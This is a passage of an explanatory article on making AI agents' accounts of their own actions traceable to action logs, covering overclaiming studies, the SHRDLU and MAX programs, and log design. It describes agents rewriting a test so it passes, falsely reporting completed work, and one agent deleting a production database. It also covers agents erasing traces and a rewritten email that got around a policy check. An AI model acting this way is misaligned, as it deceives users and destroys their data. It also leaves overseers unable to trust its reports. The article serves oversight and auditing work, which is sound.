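# Grounding AI systems' explanations of their own actions in records of what they did

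## What a grounded explanation of an action is

AI systems now edit code, run commands and change live databases, often with nobody watching each step. A person who later asks such a system what it did and why will nearly always get an answer. Software may read that answer from a record made during the work, or the system may compose it afterwards without a record. An explanation is *grounded* when a reader can trace every claim in it to an entry in a record made when the action happened. The idea is older than language models. In the early 1970s, programs that moved toy blocks around a simulated table stored their events and goals, and used them to answer "why" questions. The language-model systems of 2026 mostly compose their answers without a record, and those answers are often incomplete or false.

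### An invented run

The run below is invented, and short enough to check by eye. A programmer asks a coding agent to check eight configuration files and repair a failing test. The code under test, in handler.py, returns a wrong value. The agent takes ten actions.

| Entry | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | 1 of 40 fails |
| 2 | Read configuration file 1 | File contents |
| 3 | Read configuration file 2 | File contents |
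| 4 | Read configuration file 3 | File contents |
| 5 | Edit handler.py | File saved |
| 6 | Run the tests | Same failure |
| 7 | Read the test file | File contents |
| 8 | Edit the test to expect the wrong value | File saved |
| 9 | Run the tests | All 40 pass |
| 10 | View the changes | Both edits listed |

It then reports, "I checked all eight configuration files, fixed the handler, and all tests pass." A programmer who reads only that sentence will probably accept the work. But the handler still returns the wrong value, and the one test that used to catch the fault now passes only if the handler returns that value.

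An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as reading files or running commands. The agents discussed here combine a language model with a *harness*, ordinary software that executes the model's requests for action (its tool calls). The table is the *action log*, in which the harness, not the model, records the executed actions and their results in time order. The closing sentence is the *self-report*, the system's own account in words of what it did, and each checkable assertion in it is a *claim*. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which compares the plans, logs and reports from 5,851 real coding sessions, divides claims into three types. "Fixed the handler" is a claim about an action, and "all tests pass" is a claim about an outcome. The third type is a claim that something did not happen, such as "I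 did not touch the tests."

A language model computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the text so far. Software picks one, appends it and repeats. To take an action, the model generates a command in a fixed format, the harness runs it, and the result is added to the text from which the model continues. The model generates its self-report the same way. The results of all ten actions may be in the text as it writes, which makes an accurate report possible, but no step looks up the entries and copies them into the report, and nothing prevents the report from contradicting them.

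### Three questions about the run

The log shows that the agent opened only three of the eight configuration files, so not all the actions it reported happened. Its claim is an *overclaim*, a claim to have done work that the system's own log shows it did not do. Real agents make very similar claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, then used the tool calls to determine which files each agent had opened. Their criterion doesn't depend on the agent's intent or the quality of the finished work.

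"Fixed the handler" is harder to check. Entry 5 records a real edit to handler.py, but entry 6 shows the same failure as before, so the edit did not fix the problem. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, repeatedly found this mixture of real work and false conclusion in developers' sessions. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (the proposed change that the user was waiting for) was unchanged.

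"All tests pass" is literally true of entry 9. In one of the real sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, an agent wrote the same three words after searching the text of the test files without running any tests. A reader could not tell from the words alone which report was based on a test run.

The second question is what the report leaves out. Its *omission* is the share of log entries that none of its claims refer to. Some omission is unavoidable, because a report that mentioned everything would be as long as the log. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, the median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Nobody needs to hear about entry 10, but a programmer who knew about entry 8 would read "all tests pass" quite differently. Comparing the report with the log gives a list of the missing actions, but a person (or a rule that a person wrote) still has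 to pick out the ones that matter.

The log only partly explains why the agent took each action. It shows that the agent edited the test after a second failure and after looking at the test file, and that the next test run passed. It does not show what led the model to make the edit, and several possible causes would have left the same ten entries. The model's processing may have treated the expected value as out of date. Training may have rewarded passing tests so consistently that any route to a pass became likely. Or the wording of the request may have led to the edit, since the programmer asked for the repair of "a failing test" and changing the test is one literal reading of that.

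The log can still rule out some reasons. Suppose the agent later said it made the change because configuration file 5 specified the new value. The agent never opened file 5, so that file cannot have been the reason unless the request or another log entry supplied its contents.

The model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers or acts, could help fill the gap if the log included a line such as "the expected value looks outdated" just before entry 8. Logs rarely include such lines. Only 11.5 percent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning turns, and the median length of those turns was 40 characters, which suggests they were summaries rather than the reasoning itself. A chain of thought is also generated text and may not name what drove the action. Unlike a *post-hoc explanation*, which the system or another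 tool composes after the action, it can have influenced the action because it was written first. Finding out whether it did requires an *intervention test*, in which an experimenter changes one suspected cause, reruns the system and sees whether the action changes. For the invented run, the programmer could ask the agent to repair the handler instead of the test, and count how often it still rewrites the test.

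### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the programmer notices the altered test and asks about it, and the agent replies, "The expected value was out of date, so I updated it." This would be a good enough answer from a colleague. It is short, sounds competent, and fits the log, but it may have nothing to do with what produced the edit.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about software that makes predictions from text, describes this difference with two terms from earlier research. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. For an agent, a faithful explanation states what actually produced the action, whether or not it sounds convincing. The paper illustrates how an explanation can be plausible without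 being faithful with a component that is trained on explanations people wrote and writes its own after a model has made its decision. This training teaches the component what a good explanation sounds like but doesn't guarantee that its explanations are faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Readers' approval therefore measures plausibility. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which a prediction supposedly rested. It highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted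 content words, and would do better at their task, although the highlights have no relation to how the model reached its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg also want explanations from models that others call interpretable by design to be tested like any others. A chain of thought needs the same testing, however readable it is.

They also object to treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation that a person can read approximates a much larger computation, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use. This seems right for agents too. An account of entry 8 that correctly named the wording of the request as the main influence would leave out nearly everything that happened inside the network, but the programmer could still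 act on it by rewording the request.

Grounding is a separate property. "I edited the test after the second failure, and the tests then passed" is grounded in entries 6, 8 and 9. If "after" were replaced with "because of", the sentence would make a claim that no entry supports, though it might well be true. Papers do not always use separate terms for these properties. Yang and colleagues, for example, call any false or unsupported claim about an agent's work "unfaithful", which covers overclaims about configuration files as well as wrong reasons.

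### Who needs these explanations

Users need grounded explanations first, because the agent's report is often all they read before accepting the work. In one session from Yang and colleagues' data, an agent announced that it had repaired a database's start-up. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, and the agent only then found that its new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. After users challenged a false claim, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40 percent of their messages in these cases, against 18 percent in a comparison sample. Some of that annoyance must be at the broken software rather than the false report. But the cases include only falsehoods that a user noticed and the agent then admitted, so they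 leave out any harm from unnoticed ones.

Smyth and colleagues come closer to measuring that hidden harm. They planted defects in the files under review. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77 percent, but their users knew that part of the work remained.

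Developers who take over the code later rely on the same reports, as do other agents that resume the work in a new session. Yang and colleagues point out that a false claim missed in the first review may never be checked again, because whoever continues the work reads the report and does not retrace the actions. In the invented run, the next developer to correct the handler would see a test fail and might well undo the correction.

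The companies that build the models also need to know why a model acted as it did, so that they can fix the cause. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that a model can take a shortcut or pursue the wrong objective and still produce output that looks correct. A false explanation then leads the company to fix the wrong thing. Clearer instructions would help if the wording of the request led to entry 8, but they might do very little if the training reward led to it.

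The stakes can be higher for investigators. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and the resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The cloud provider, Railway, later said it had restored the data. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote "I violated every principle I was given" and "I guessed instead of verifying", as quoted in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

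This is a post-hoc explanation written in reply to an upset customer, which is a reason not to treat it as testimony, even though it is unflattering. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce text in the form of an apology because they echo the kinds of things people say. A confession of carelessness is what people say after deleting a database. A log could confirm that the agent ran the command unasked and without checking first. But whether it "guessed" depends on what caused the action, and there are other accounts of the cause. The OECD entry attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task, while Live Science, following Crane, describes an agent that set out to fix a problem with its login credentials. Neither publication reports a test that would decide between these accounts.

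Much of what another company would need to prevent a repeat comes from Crane's account of the systems involved and is missing from the quoted confession. The agent found a digital key in an unrelated file, and the key allowed it to delete live data. Railway's interface didn't ask for confirmation, and the backups were stored close enough to the database to be deleted with it.

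## How SHRDLU and MAX answered "why" from stored events

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, is the simplest complete example of a program that explains its actions from a record. A person typed English sentences on a teletype. The program moved blocks around a simulated table on a television screen and answered questions about the blocks and about its own earlier moves. Winograd's doctoral thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), explains how the program stored those moves. His later book chapter, *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, includes a sample dialogue of 44 exchanges with comments.

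Winograd was mainly studying how people use language in context, and people constantly refer to earlier events. When the person in the dialogue mentions "the one which I told you to pick up", the program needs a record of past commands to work out which block that is, and it could also use this record to answer "why".

### The blocks and the stored facts

The simulated scene contains a table, a box, several blocks and pyramids, and one robot hand. The program starts with the shape, size, colour and position of every object. Positions are coordinates from 0 to 1200 in three directions, and objects never rotate. The scene is a *micro-world*, a small artificial domain in which the program has complete information about every object, property and possible action. The hand's actions are the only events in it, so an event is missing from the record only if Winograd chose to leave it out.

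The program stores what is currently true as a list of short facts. `(COLOR-OF B1 RED)` means that block B1 is red, and `(SUPPORT B1 B2)` means that B1 is holding up B2. Whenever an object moves, small procedures delete the facts that have become false and add the new ones. Events also have names, so facts can refer to them. For example, `(CAUSE EVENT27 EVENT29)` means that event 27 caused event 29. The program can therefore search for a past action much as it searches for a red block.

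### Goals that call other goals

Each of SHRDLU's procedures tries to achieve one kind of goal. CLEARTOP, for example, clears the top of an object. It checks whether the object is supporting anything and, if so, calls another procedure, GET-RID-OF, to remove it. It repeats this until the top is empty.

Suppose the hand is holding block B2 when a person tells the program to grasp B1. GRASP checks that B1 is something the hand can move and that the hand isn't already holding it. Then it finds B2 in the hand and has to get rid of it. At one moment during this work, the goals in progress form the following stack, in which each goal has called the one below it:

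```
GRASP B1
  GET-RID-OF B2
    PUTON B2 TABLE1
      PUT B2 (453 201 0)
        MOVEHAND (553 301 100)
```

PUTON has found an empty place on the table, and PUT has calculated where the hand must go to set B2 down there. The two sets of coordinates differ because the program locates a block by its front lower left corner, while the hand holds it by the centre of its top. Once the hand is empty, GRASP calls CLEARTOP in case something is on B1, then moves the hand to B1.

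Over a whole task, these calls make up a *goal tree*, the record of which goal called which subgoal, down to single movements. Winograd gives a simple rule for each kind of question:

- "Why" moves one step up the tree. If a person asks why the program put B2 on the table, it finds the goal that called PUTON and answers "to get rid of it". A second "why" moves up again, to the goal of grasping B1.
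- "How" lists the subgoals directly below the goal in question.
- "When" names the main goal that was under way at the time.

The program names the goal whose procedure made the call, so it does not have to work out a motive afterwards, and its explanation is faithful as well as grounded. If nothing had been standing on an object, CLEARTOP would not have called GET-RID-OF, and nothing would have been removed.

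### What SHRDLU stored about each event

The goal stack disappears as the procedures finish, so the program has to save what it will need to answer later questions. In Winograd's thesis, a procedure whose work is worth storing calls the function MEMORY when it starts and MEMOREND when it ends. MEMOREND creates the event. If the person has asked the program to pick up B1, MEMOREND adds a fact such as `(PICKUP E2 B1)`, where E2 names the event, and attaches a start time, an end time and a reason to E2. The list of these events is the program's *event memory*.

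The times come from a *logical clock*, a counter that starts at 0 and advances by one whenever anything moves. The program uses these times to put events in order, and because each event has a start and an end, it can also tell that one happened during another. To answer "Did you pick up B1 before you built the stack?", it looks for events in which it picked up B1 and compares their times with those of the stacking.

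An event's reason is the name of another event, the nearest stored goal above it in the tree. A goal that comes directly from the person's sentence has no goal above it, so the program stores as its reason a special symbol meaning "because you asked me to".

Winograd's program stores the larger goals in the tree, such as PUTON and STACKUP, and discards single steps such as MOVEHAND. It stores a pickup as an event only when the person asked for one, and infers the others. The hand must pick up a block before putting it somewhere, so the program also looks through the PUTON events when it searches for pickups. It keeps a separate list of every movement of an object and where the object ended up, and can use that list to reconstruct any earlier arrangement of the blocks.

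An ordinary relational database could hold the same records, as van Bergen explains in *Processing SHRDLU demo sentence "Why?" with NLI-GO* (2022), an account of re-creating the sample dialogue with new software. Each event has a start time, an end time and a parent event, and the clock advances by one with each basic action. The table below shows one branch of SHRDLU's goal tree in that form. Goals E1 to E4 come from SHRDLU's answers, while E5, the event names and the times are invented to complete the example.

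| Event | Goal | Start | End | Parent event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Stack up three blocks | 12 | 28 | The person's request |
| E2 | Put the red cube on a large green cube | 20 | 28 | E1 |
| E3 | Clean off the red cube | 20 | 24 | E2 |
| E4 | Get rid of the green pyramid | 20 | 24 | E3 |
| E5 | Put the green pyramid on the table | 20 | 24 | E4 |

The program uses these records to answer "why" by following the link to the parent event. Van Bergen still needed four months to get a single "Why?" from the dialogue working, and most of the difficulties he describes were with language. The software had to work out that "Why?" meant "Why did you pick it up?", that "it" was still the green pyramid, and that the reply should say "it" too. Current language models do this easily.

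### Questions 23 to 32

Earlier in the dialogue, the person asked for a stack of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. The program chose a green cube, and moved a green pyramid off the small red cube so it could use the red cube. In response to two later commands, it moved the red cube elsewhere and put the green pyramid back on top of it.

In question 23, the user asks whether the program had touched any pyramid before that last move. The program finds the move in its event memory, looks for earlier contact with a pyramid, and answers "yes, the green one". In question 24, the user asks when it picked that pyramid up. The program answers by naming its main goal at the time, which was stacking up the three blocks.

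The next five questions all ask why, and the answers move up the table. The program picked up the pyramid "to get rid of it" (E4). It did that "to clean off the red cube" (E3), and it cleaned off the cube "to put it on a large green cube" (E2). It did that to stack up the three blocks (E1). The fifth answer is "because you asked me to". The explanation has to stop there because the program has no record of why the person wanted a stack.

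The program reached the first of these answers indirectly. Question 25 is about a pickup that happened in the course of other work, and the program did not store such pickups. It presumably found the event in which it put the pyramid down, E5 in the table, and took the reason from there.

The third answer shows the effect of storing only part of the tree. In the simplified procedures in Winograd's thesis, PUTON calls PUT, PUT calls GRASP, and GRASP calls CLEARTOP, so the immediate reason for cleaning off the red cube would be to grasp it. The program skips GRASP and PUT and gives the goal of putting the cube on the green one, which is what the rule for reasons would produce if the program had stored neither. The person gets less detail, but every goal the program gives is still one that led to the action.

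In the fourth answer, the program lists the blocks it stacked. The request had left a choice between a green cube and a pyramid, and Winograd comments that the program remembers what it did, not how the person worded the request. The event memory can't explain why the program chose a green cube, because an event contains a goal, two times and a reason, but not the alternatives that the program did not choose.

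In question 30, the user asks how SHRDLU built the stack. The answer has six steps: the hand put a large red block on the table, a large green cube on the block and the red cube on the green cube, and let go each time. It leaves out moving the pyramid, which was a subgoal of a subgoal, because SHRDLU goes down only one level of subgoals when it answers "how". But a further question can reveal what was left out. When the user asks in question 31 how many objects SHRDLU touched while building the stack, it answers four, and the fourth must be the pyramid.

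In question 32, the person asks what the red cube was supporting before the program started to clean it off. The program finds the answer, the green pyramid, in its list of movements. The person then says that there were five blocks to the left of the box at that time. The program replies that there were only four, and lists them. It had accepted the person's earlier statements about who owned which blocks because it had no information of its own about ownership. But it has complete information about locations, so it checks any statement about them.

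### A question about something that never happened

Near the end of the dialogue, the person names the biggest block "superblock" and asks whether the program has picked it up since they began, which it has. Question 42 is "why did you drop it?" The program says it takes "it" to mean the superblock, then replies, "I can't explain a non-existent event."

Winograd calls it a loaded question to ask why SHRDLU dropped a block, because SHRDLU never dropped one. The answering routines look for the event before they look for its reason, and they find no record of a dropped block. This check takes little programming, but it prevents a serious error. Without it, a system can give a plausible explanation of an action it never took.

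A missing entry proves that an event didn't happen only if the program would have recorded it. The blocks world meets that condition for drops, because only the hand can move anything and the program controls the hand. If the program searched only for events labelled PICKUP, it would wrongly deny having picked up the green pyramid, so it also infers pickups from PUTON events.

### MAX and its single array

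*Memory Model for a Robot* (Perkins, 1974) describes MAX, a program from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that kept a different kind of record for the same blocks. Perkins tried it on Winograd's questions and 22 new ones. MAX did not understand English, so Perkins typed the questions in a formal notation and added English versions to the printed dialogue later.

MAX writes everything that happens into one numbered, time-ordered array, which Perkins called the Grapevine. The entries include commands, questions, actions, reasons, failures and the program's own answers, each labeled by type. The command to stack three blocks takes up 37 entries, from the person's request at entry 134 to MAX's "OK" at entry 170.

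The array also explains failures. When the person says "grasp the pyramid" in a scene with three pyramids, SHRDLU replies that it doesn't understand which one the person means. In MAX, the procedure that looks for the pyramid stores an entry that records that too many objects fit the description and lists the names of all three. Another procedure turns this entry into a sentence. Perkins found these entries very useful for debugging, because an error usually showed up in the procedure where it occurred or in the next one.

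To answer questions about what it could do, MAX runs its procedures in an imaginary copy of the scene. When the person asks whether it could stack up three red blocks, it builds the stack there and answers, "Yes I imagine I could do that." The entries from this trial are labeled THOUGHT, so MAX never reports an imagined action as something it did. When the person next asks whether it could pick up a red block, MAX finds a real pickup in the array and answers that it already did that. When asked about a stack of any three blocks, it finds the imagined stack and answers, "Yes I already figured that out."

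MAX also uses the imaginary scene to answer questions about the past. To find out what the red cube was supporting before it was cleared, MAX undoes its recorded moves in the imaginary scene one at a time, latest first, until it reaches the moment in question, then checks what is on the cube. MAX stores both values only where the real and imaginary scenes differ, instead of copying the whole database, so the extra storage grows with the number of differences.

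Reconstruction took longer than looking up a reason. MAX answered most "why" questions in 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, but the question about the red cube took 2.5 seconds. A later question, about where the blocks stood when MAX picked up the big red block at the start of the dialogue, took 14.8 seconds. By then the person had told MAX to remove two green cubes from the scene, so it had to restore them from the array, which held a full description of every deleted object.

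Perkins acknowledges that the array cannot handle simultaneous events so simply. Every entry comes before or after every other, so two simultaneous events would still get different numbers. SHRDLU's start and end times could at least represent an overlap. In practice, neither program needed to represent overlaps, since there was only one hand.

MAX was also asked about dropping the superblock, and answered "I don't remember doing that." This reply is more cautious than SHRDLU's, and the caution is sensible because a search of the array matches action words exactly. MAX had let go of this block much earlier, after setting it on the table, but had stored the action as RELEASE, so a search for DROP could not find it. The answer is still right, because setting a block down is not dropping it, but it would have misled a person who used "drop" loosely.

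### Why MAX's reasons were less helpful

Asked when it picked up the green pyramid, MAX, unlike SHRDLU, gives the most recent occasion, when it put the pyramid back on the red cube. Perkins had to add a question about the first occasion to get an answer about the stacking. That answer, like SHRDLU's, names the blocks the program actually stacked rather than the choice the person offered.

Seven "why" questions follow, where SHRDLU's dialogue has five. The table shows the entries that MAX used to answer them, in plain English.

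| Action entry | Action | Reason entry | Stored reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | Grasp the green pyramid | 153 | To take it off the red cube |
| 157 | Take the pyramid off the red cube | 158 | To put the red cube on the green cube |
| 160 | Let go of the pyramid | 161 | To move the hand to the red cube |
| 162 | Move the hand to the red cube | 163 | To have the hand grasping the red cube |
| 164 | Grasp the red cube | 165 | To move the red cube |
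| 166 | Move the red cube | 167 | To put it on the green cube |
| 168 | Put the red cube on the green cube | 169 | The person set the task |

MAX's first two answers are as good as SHRDLU's. It says that it grasped the pyramid to take it off the red cube, and that it cleared the red cube to put that cube on the green one. The person then asks "why did you do that?" Here "that" seems to mean putting the red cube on the green cube, and a useful answer would mention the stack. MAX instead says that it wanted to move its hand from one set of three coordinates to another. Its next answer is that the "grasp-status" of its hand would then equal grasping "BLOCK(B5)", the program's internal name for the red cube. After one more answer full of coordinates, MAX repeats the reason it gave four questions earlier, to put the red cube on the green cube. It answers "because you ask me to" only after that.

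This detour occurs because each formal question is a request for the reason for the next action in the array, within two entries of the last reason given. After entry 158, the next action is entry 160, letting go of the pyramid, so the answer about moving the hand is the stored reason for letting go. SHRDLU's chain of answers moves up through larger and larger goals, whereas MAX's moves forward in time, and most of its answers name only the next thing the hand did.

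Some of these reasons are also slightly inaccurate. According to Perkins, the procedure for grasping an object calls RELEASE to empty the hand, then calls another procedure to move it. Letting go of the pyramid and moving the hand were therefore both steps towards grasping the red cube. The array records the second step as the reason for the first, although the hand could have moved while holding the pyramid. The answer is grounded, since anyone can trace it to entry 161, but a parent link to the grasp would have been more faithful.

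MAX's finer record does have advantages. Its answer to "how did you do it?" is tedious to read, at 15 lines, six of them with coordinates, but it includes the pyramid coming off the red cube, which SHRDLU's six steps leave out. MAX also reports touching three objects during the stacking, where SHRDLU reported four. Both counts can be right, because SHRDLU began its stack by putting the large red block on the table, and in MAX's scene the block was already there.

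Winograd chose in advance which of SHRDLU's goals to store, and its answers gave about the level of detail a person would choose. However, the program cannot answer questions about the steps it discarded. MAX kept those steps but had no rule for skipping the ones a person would not care about. A program could combine the two approaches by storing every step with its parent and leaving out the small steps only when it answers.

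### What the programs could not explain

In question 11 of Winograd's dialogue, the person asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid. SHRDLU answers "I don't know." The scene contains no example, and Winograd notes that the program cannot examine the details of its own procedures, although these determine what it can do. When the person then tells SHRDLU to stack up two pyramids, it tries, fails and says "I can't", without giving a reason.

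MAX does better on the same question. It tries to put one pyramid on another in its imaginary scene, and the procedure that looks for a free spot fails and stores the reason. MAX then answers no, because a block with a pointed top does not support any object. It has run a procedure and reported the message Perkins wrote for that kind of failure, but it has not read its own procedures either. Perkins also notes that a new shape, such as a block with a peaked top, would require changes to the code. If the person had then asked why a pointed top can't support anything, neither program would have had an entry to consult, because the rule came from the programmer and not from any event.

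## Keeping a record that can support explanations

In SHRDLU, one program chose every move, made it and recorded it. A language-model agent's work is spread over the model, the harness and any servers or other agents involved. The log's designer must decide how much of this work to record, which software writes the entries, and how to order, link and protect them. A bad choice on any of these leaves some later question unanswered.

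### What each entry should contain

The ten-entry log of the invented run would leave many questions unanswered. Entry 5 shows that the agent edited handler.py, but not which lines it changed, so nobody could tell later whether the edit was a sensible attempt. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fault in a database log that lists each call but leaves out the query and the returned data.

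A useful entry records the action with its exact arguments, the result, the state before and after, the instruction the action served, and the model version, since an intervention test has to rerun the same model. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for a prototype logging system. Three of them separately record the action the model proposed, the action the software ran, and the effects. The other five hold the verdict of any automatic safety rule, any human approval, the documents and tool outputs the agent drew on, the versions of the code, and the agent that delegated the task.

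The log should also record blocked attempts. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant entries, the log cannot show whether the agent complied, however many events it holds.

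Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an attack in which a document contained malicious instructions for the agent, then searched the log for the safety check on the resulting command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was correct, while a lookup by field returned only the correct one.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long run the harness may replace earlier messages with a summary. If the record keeps only the latest version of the conversation, nobody can find out whether a user's instruction was still in the model's input when the agent broke it. The harness should therefore store exactly what it sends with each model call. It can save space by storing each repeated passage once.

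Chains of thought raise a similar problem when the company that runs the model returns only a summary. If the summary before entry 8 doesn't mention the expected value, a reader of the log can't tell whether the value was missing from the full reasoning too or only from the summary. An entry that holds a summary should at least be labeled as one.

The record also needs a copy of each file from before and after every change, because the final version may not show what happened. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a file monitor outside the agents' environment showed that in 10 of the 62 trials where planted code ran, agents had deleted or overwritten the trace it left.

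### Who writes the record

The harness should write the log, because it runs the commands and can copy them and their results directly. Entries written by the model could be false for the same reasons as its self-report.

But a harness's records can also be wrong. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made, though each record looked complete. Dai and colleagues also audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

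Their remedy is a second record, which they call a ledger, written by software that the harness doesn't control. It logs all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that starts and every file that changes. A program then compares the two records to find events missing from the harness's record and entries that may be invented because they don't appear in the ledger. On runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and the check for invented entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

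Careful reading was an unreliable way to detect altered records. In an earlier set of runs, the model that best told altered records from clean ones flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the clean ones. A panel of people flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the clean ones.

Recording processes and files matters because a harness could give false information to the model too. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failing test results into passing ones before either the model or the record received them, so the false results also appeared in the ledger of model traffic. But the ledger also held the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. An exit code reveals little about most other outputs, and the tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method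 may miss more in longer and more varied work.

Outside a test environment, the second writer can be any system the action must pass through. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm whose policy requires a person to approve every attachment its agent emails outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, and the mail gateway's log shows the delivery, but the server that issues approvals has no approval on file. With only the agent's log, an auditor would probably have accepted the click as approval.

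### Ordering events from several agents

A single harness can number its entries with one counter, much like SHRDLU's clock. But subagents, which a main agent starts to do part of its task, may run on different computers whose clocks show different times. In the made-up example below, a settings file starts with a timeout of 10 and 1 retry. Subagent A has to raise the timeout to 30, and subagent B has to raise the retries to 5. Each reads the whole file and later writes the whole file back. The rows list the events in the order they happened, and B's clock is three seconds slow.

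| Action | Time on the agent's computer | Counter at the file store | File afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads | 10:00:01 | 2 | Timeout 10, retries 1 |
| B reads | 09:59:59 | 3 | Timeout 10, retries 1 |
| A writes | 10:00:05 | 5 | Timeout 30, retries 1 |
| B writes | 10:00:04 | 6 | Timeout 10, retries 5 |

B's write erased A's change. But when the log is sorted by the computers' timestamps, A appears to have written last, and nothing in the log explains why the timeout is still 10.

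Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) defines the order of events without using real time. One event happened before another if it came earlier in the same process, if it was the sending of a message and the other was its receipt, or if a chain of such steps leads from the first to the second. Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, so neither can have influenced the other.

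Logical clocks number events so that any event that could have influenced another has the lower number. Each process raises its counter with every event and attaches the current value to every message. The receiver then sets its own counter higher than both its old value and the value in the message.

If only A and B keep counters and they exchange no messages, each numbers its read 1 and its write 2. Lamport breaks such ties with an arbitrary fixed order of the processes, which gives everyone the same list but doesn't show which write came last. The agents affected each other through the file, which had no counter. Lamport gives the example of a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who enters another request elsewhere. The second request can get the lower number because the system has no record of the call.

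The solution here is to give the file store a counter and treat each read or write as an exchange of messages:

1. A sends its read request at 1. The store handles it at 2, and A receives the reply at 3.
2. B sends its read request at 1. The store is already at 2, so it handles the request at 3, and B receives the reply at 4.
3. A sends its write at 4, and the store handles it at 5.
4. B sends its write at 5. The store is also at 5, so it handles the write at 6.

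The store's numbers now give the true order, but they don't show whether B took A's change into account, because a lower number doesn't prove influence. A *vector clock*, which keeps a separate counter for each participant, can show this. Under the rules in *The Computer System Trail* (2026), each participant raises its own counter at every event. When it receives a message, it also sets its counter for every other participant to the higher of its current value and the value in the message.

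With the counters in the order A, B, store, the store's handling of A's write has the vector (3, 1, 3), and B's write request has (1, 3, 2). One event can have happened before the other only if none of its numbers is higher than the other's. Here the first vector is higher for A and lower for B, so the events are concurrent, and B sent its version without having received A's.

*Token Coherence* (2026) points out that a version number is enough for a single file. Several files that depend on one another may need vector clocks. If the log entry for B's write showed that B had worked from version 1 when the file was already at version 2, the mistake would be directly visible.

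Concurrency errors occur in real agent systems. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduces a silently lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a subtler case in which two agents never wrote to the same object. One agent was repairing services that ran a faulty version of their software, while the other was preparing a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the software version before the repair. Both reported success, but the trial copy ran the faulty version. Each agent's log, read alone, shows a task done as requested, so an investigator needs both logs, in a common order, to explain the result.

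### Linking each event to what led to it

A log also needs to link each action to the request or event that led to it. SHRDLU used a link to the parent goal for this. When a main agent calls a subagent, the harness can store a pointer from the subagent's first action to the call that started the subagent.

Without this pointer, a true report can look false. Suppose the agent in the invented run had given configuration files 4 to 8 to a subagent. If the harness stored the subagent's actions elsewhere, the main log would still show only three opened files, and "I checked all eight configuration files" would look like an overclaim. Smyth and colleagues faced this problem when they measured which files agents had opened. The command-line programs they tested stored subagent activity in different ways, so they first merged the subagents' records into the main ones.

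Chains of delegation can also cross company boundaries. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records agent B's request to an outside service but not that agent A had given B the task. An investigator could identify the agent that made the request but not who was responsible for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues' format records the delegation by storing a fingerprint of the event in A's log that started B's work.

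W3C PROV, a standard vocabulary for describing where data came from, has names for such links. It divides the world into *entities*, such as files, *activities*, such as edits, and *agents*, which can be people or software. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend it to cover prompts, model calls and tool calls. Entry 8, the edit to the test, would produce these links, among others:

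| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | used | Old test file |
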